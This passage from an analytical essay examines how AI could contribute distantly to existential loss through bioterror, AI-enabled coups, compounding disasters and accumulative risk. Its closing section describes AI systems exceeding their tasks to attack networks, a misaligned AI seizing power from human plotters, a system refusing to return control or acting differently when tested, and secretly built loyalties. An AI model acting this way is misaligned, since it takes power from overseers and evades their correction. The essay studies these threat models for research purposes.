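AI could also weaken Kallenborn and Ackerman's argument about groups. A lone attacker who can't find like-minded accomplices might get some of the missing expertise from a chatbot instead.

### A weapon that spreads by itself

An infectious disease can keep spreading without further action by the attacker, because its victims pass it on. Kallenborn and Ackerman regard biological weapons as the only existing weapons that terrorists could plausibly make and use by themselves to threaten humanity directly. The attackers could finish their work before society failed, and AI would have contributed even earlier. So if a pathogen could kill everyone, an attack could reach existential scale even if AI were only a distant link.

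However, such a disease would still have to reach almost every isolated community, and a pathogen can't plan another way in when an island closes its borders.

Experts disagree about whether terrorists could ever overcome these obstacles. Kallenborn and Ackerman cite some who think the technical difficulties will persist and others who consider severe biological threats almost certain as the technology spreads. They themselves think terrorists might be able to use an existential pathogen in the not-too-distant future, but that natural barriers and human countermeasures make this very difficult.

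A small group could also try to exploit weapons that states already have. Kallenborn and Ackerman consider whether terrorists could provoke a nuclear war by making one country believe that another had attacked it. AI might help by producing false evidence. For this to work, leaders would have to respond in a particular way, probably during an existing crisis. Even then, a nuclear war would probably leave billions of people alive, so the loss would be existential only if the survivors never recovered.

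### When a second disaster prevents recovery

A world that could recover from one disaster might not recover from two. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) notes that harms from AI could weaken society's ability to respond and leave it more vulnerable to a later pandemic or nuclear war. Kallenborn and Ackerman describe a scenario in which this happens without anyone intending it. Terrorists use an engineered pathogen to kill many people, but nowhere near everyone. Frightened governments then restrict biological research so tightly that scientists can't respond properly when a much worse natural disease appears.

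We can estimate how much a second disaster might matter with some invented numbers. Suppose that very large disasters happen at random, once every 500 years on average, and that recovery takes 200 years. The chance of another disaster before recovery is complete is

1 − e^(−200/500) ≈ 33%.

Suppose one disaster alone has a 1% chance of causing irreversible collapse, but a second one during recovery raises this to 20%. The chance of irreversible collapse after the first disaster is then 0.67 × 1% + 0.33 × 20%, or about 7%, mostly because of the possibility of a second disaster. If people could recover in 100 years instead of 200, the figure would fall to about 4%.

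These disasters might not be independent. Hunger after the first could lead to wars, which would make a second more likely. But a new disease would spread slowly if few people travelled, and many nuclear missiles would stop working after decades without maintenance.

AI might have nothing to do with the second disaster. Its help with the first attack would still be a cause of the permanent loss under the but-for test, as long as an undamaged world would have survived the second disaster. The help would be a very distant cause, because the loss would also depend on a disaster the attackers didn't plan.

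In principle, even a small attack could lead to extinction if it removed the last protection against another danger. Kallenborn and Ackerman's example is a terrorist who sabotages a mission to deflect a large asteroid. If AI had only helped the terrorist get past security, AI would be a distant link in the events that killed everyone on Earth. But the sabotage would only have this effect if an asteroid was already about to hit and nobody could replace the mission in time. Most protective work doesn't have such a deadline. For example, governments could hold another climate conference if terrorists disrupted one.

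### Seizing power without mass death

A small group that permanently took control of the world would cause an existential loss under the broad definition, even if it killed hardly anyone. *AI-enabled coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is the best-known study of how AI could help a small group seize power.

People who seize power have always needed many others to cooperate. Soldiers have to follow orders and officials have to keep the government running, and either can refuse. The Soviet coup of August 1991 failed partly because troops would not storm the Russian parliament. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials, a group trying to seize power would need far fewer people to cooperate.

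Davidson and his co-authors identify three main dangers. AI systems might be loyal to a particular leader instead of the law. Someone might secretly build a loyalty into systems that a government or army later relies on. And a few people might have exclusive access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

A coup in one country would be existential only if its leaders went on to control enough of the world to determine humanity's future, and kept that control permanently. In *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, Martin considers stable global totalitarianism unlikely but rates its severity as moderate to high. He rates war caused or worsened by AI as more plausible and more severe. He says these ratings come from intuition, not rigorous analysis.

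AI could remove two common threats to a dictatorship. Automated guards might never change sides, and an AI system could keep enforcing the founder's wishes after the founder died. But AI would no longer be a distant link if machines found and arrested the regime's opponents, because it would carry out the last step even though people gave the orders.

Plotters could use AI only to plan a coup and write propaganda, in which case AI would be a distant link. The plotters would still need human soldiers and successors, who might change their minds. A takeover therefore seems most likely to be permanent when AI replaces these people.

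### Decisive and accumulative risk

Most discussions of AI and existential risk focus on a single abrupt event. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this decisive risk and contrasts it with accumulative risk, in which many smaller harms from AI gradually weaken society until a further event causes an irreversible collapse. That event could be fairly modest, and a healthier society might have survived it.

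An accumulative catastrophe can end in the same loss as a decisive one, in which a single superintelligent system disrupts the whole world. The accumulative kind happens when many separate systems damage different parts of society and these kinds of damage make one another worse.

Kasirzadeh illustrates accumulative risk with an imagined world in 2040. AI-generated forgeries have ruined public debate, governments watch their citizens closely, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash and people riot. Order is hard to restore because people no longer trust official information, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

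AI directly causes the blackout in this story, but it is only a distant link in much of the earlier damage. People chose to spread the forgeries, and companies chose to replace their workers. Without those choices, the blackout might have been a terrible but temporary emergency.

Bales makes a similar argument about a "polycrisis", a set of crises that interact and do more harm together than they would separately. Suppose a cyberattack alone would kill 100 people and an epidemic alone would kill 1,000. If the cyberattack shuts down hospitals during the epidemic and 3,000 people die in total, the interaction accounts for 1,900 of the deaths.

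To explain why harms from AI might interact in this way, Bales describes four ways in which they could weaken society:

- Unemployment and inequality could lead to unrest and make governments less effective.
- Repeated emergencies could use up money, staff and public patience.
- Rich and powerful people could protect themselves from the damage and so have little reason to fix it.
- Disinformation could prevent people from agreeing on what the problem is.

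An existential loss could follow if a small group gained extreme and lasting power, if people gradually handed most decisions to competing AI systems, or if an AI took over a society too weak to stop it. None of these requires civilisation to collapse, so the argument doesn't depend on whether survivors could rebuild. Bales claims only that such a catastrophe is plausible enough to deserve study, and deliberately focuses on what could go wrong. One harm can also reduce others, as when a dramatic accident leads to better regulation.

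The hardest part of Kasirzadeh's scenario to establish is that the collapse would be irreversible. She considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity's prospects, and replies that today's world is much more closely connected. Her example is COVID-19, which disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. This is a good reason to expect a collapse to spread, but it doesn't suggest that the collapse would last, since most of those economies and supply chains recovered within a few years.

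Martin imagines a similar disaster with a different ending. A computer virus spreads from banks to hospitals and defence systems, and tens of millions of people lose access to their money, but experts slowly rebuild. He considers such decay likely, but sees no obvious path from it to existential catastrophe unless dangerous weapons also spread. Neither story is evidence about whether a society would recover, because each author chose the ending.

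### Can several attacks be one existential event?

Ord, whom Kasirzadeh quotes, thinks of an existential catastrophe as a single decisive event, not several events that are bad in total. Many definitions of smaller catastrophes also exclude a slow series of attacks. California's SB 53 counts only losses from a single incident, and the 2022 forecasting tournament counted a catastrophe only if more than a tenth of humanity died within five years. A series of attacks over 20 years could ruin civilisation without meeting either condition.

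Greaves's expected-value definition can include a series of attacks if we treat the series as one event. Suppose each attack destroys 40% of the future's remaining expected value. No single attack reaches even the lower threshold of 50%. Two attacks leave 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%, of the original value, so together they destroy 64% and pass that threshold. Five attacks destroy about 92%, which also passes the 90% threshold.

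The same calculation would let us combine unrelated disasters, such as a cyberattack in Brazil and an epidemic in India 30 years later, so we should count attacks as one event only if they are connected. The same people might have planned them all, they might all have relied on the same AI model, or an earlier attack might have made a later one possible or more damaging.

Investigators would look for different evidence of each connection. Messages and payments could reveal a common plan, and an AI company's records might show that several groups of attackers had used its model. To find out whether one attack made another worse, investigators could compare places the first attack damaged with similar places it missed. If an epidemic killed 3% of people in cities where an earlier cyberattack had disabled hospital computers, but 1% in similar cities where the computers still worked, the cyberattack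 probably tripled the death toll in the cities it hit.

The scale of the loss depends more on whether the attacks made one another worse than on whether the attackers had a common plan, and attacks can worsen one another even if the attackers have never heard of each other. A common plan matters most for deciding whom to blame. Use of the same AI model doesn't show that the attackers planned together or that their attacks worsened one another, since two unrelated groups may well use the same chatbot if millions of people do.

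The comparison between cities would be least useful in the largest disasters. If an attack damaged every country, investigators would have no undamaged places for comparison, and there might be few investigators left.

### Could the survivors rebuild?

People who think a distant contribution from AI can't lead to an existential loss usually expect survivors to recover, and there is some historical support for this. The Black Death killed between a third and a half of Europe's population in about five years, yet Europe's states, towns and universities survived. The collapse of the Western Roman Empire was more serious, but cities and scholarship continued elsewhere, especially in the eastern half of the empire.

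We can learn little from either example about a world in which industrial civilisation had failed everywhere. The survivors would have books, refined metal from the ruins, and the knowledge that modern technology is possible. But much of the easily reached coal and oil would already be gone, and most of the people who know how to run complex machinery might be dead.

Before any disaster, engineers could test whether a small town can make fertiliser, basic medicines and electricity using only simple tools and local materials. Governments could measure how long isolated regions could feed themselves without imports. Success would be strong evidence that recovery from a disaster is possible, while failure would be weaker evidence against it because real survivors would have centuries to keep trying.

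### Is losing self-government enough?

The disagreement about permanent disempowerment is partly about how to define existential loss, which experiments cannot settle. Only the broad definition includes permanent disempowerment. Torres's 2016 definition falls between the narrow and broad ones. It includes a permanent and severe reduction in quality of life, and Torres suggests life in present-day North Korea as an example. That definition might not cover people who lived comfortably under rulers they could never remove, although they would have lost control of their future.

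Whether a seizure of power would be permanent is a factual question. A dictatorship can outlast its founder. The Soviet Union lasted about 70 years, and the Kim family has ruled North Korea since 1948. But both regimes faced other countries that could offer an alternative, help their opponents or put pressure on their leaders. No government has ruled the whole world, so we don't know whether a global dictatorship would last longer because it had no foreign enemies or break up because its leaders fought one another.

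Observing how AI changes existing dictatorships would provide better evidence. Permanent rule would become more plausible if AI surveillance let these regimes detect nearly every plot and if they regularly survived a leader's death without a power struggle. It would become less plausible if officials kept finding ways to turn the surveillance systems against their rulers.

### Can an AI-assisted attack become AI-driven?

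A group might use AI to help with an attack and then lose control of the AI. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *AI-enabled coups* argues that this is likely in a coup. The plotters would have to trust their AI systems to seize power and could not easily use people to keep those systems in check, so a misaligned AI could take power for itself. The commenter concedes that if the AI systems did hand power to the plotters, that would be evidence that the systems were following instructions.

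Bales makes a related point about societies already in crisis. If people had given AI systems control of important institutions and could no longer coordinate well, an AI would need less ability to take over and would risk less by trying. Kallenborn and Ackerman suggest that the response to an attack could create the same danger. A frightened government might remove the safeguards from a superintelligent AI so it could hunt down terrorists, and then lose control of it.

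The 2026 break-ins are some evidence that AI agents can go from an assigned task to an attack nobody ordered. But breaking into computer networks is far from holding political or military power against human opposition, which nobody has observed an AI system do.

Researchers could investigate this by giving an AI system broad control of a simulated government or company for a long time, then ordering it to hand that control back. A refusal would be a clear warning, but obedience would be less informative because the system might recognise the test or behave differently when it had real power. Giving the system larger responsibilities in real organisations would make the test more realistic, but also more dangerous if the system refused.

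If an AI-assisted attack became AI-driven and ended in an existential loss, AI would have been a distant link only at the beginning. The people who started the attack would still share the blame, but the permanent loss would come from what the AI did after they lost control of it.
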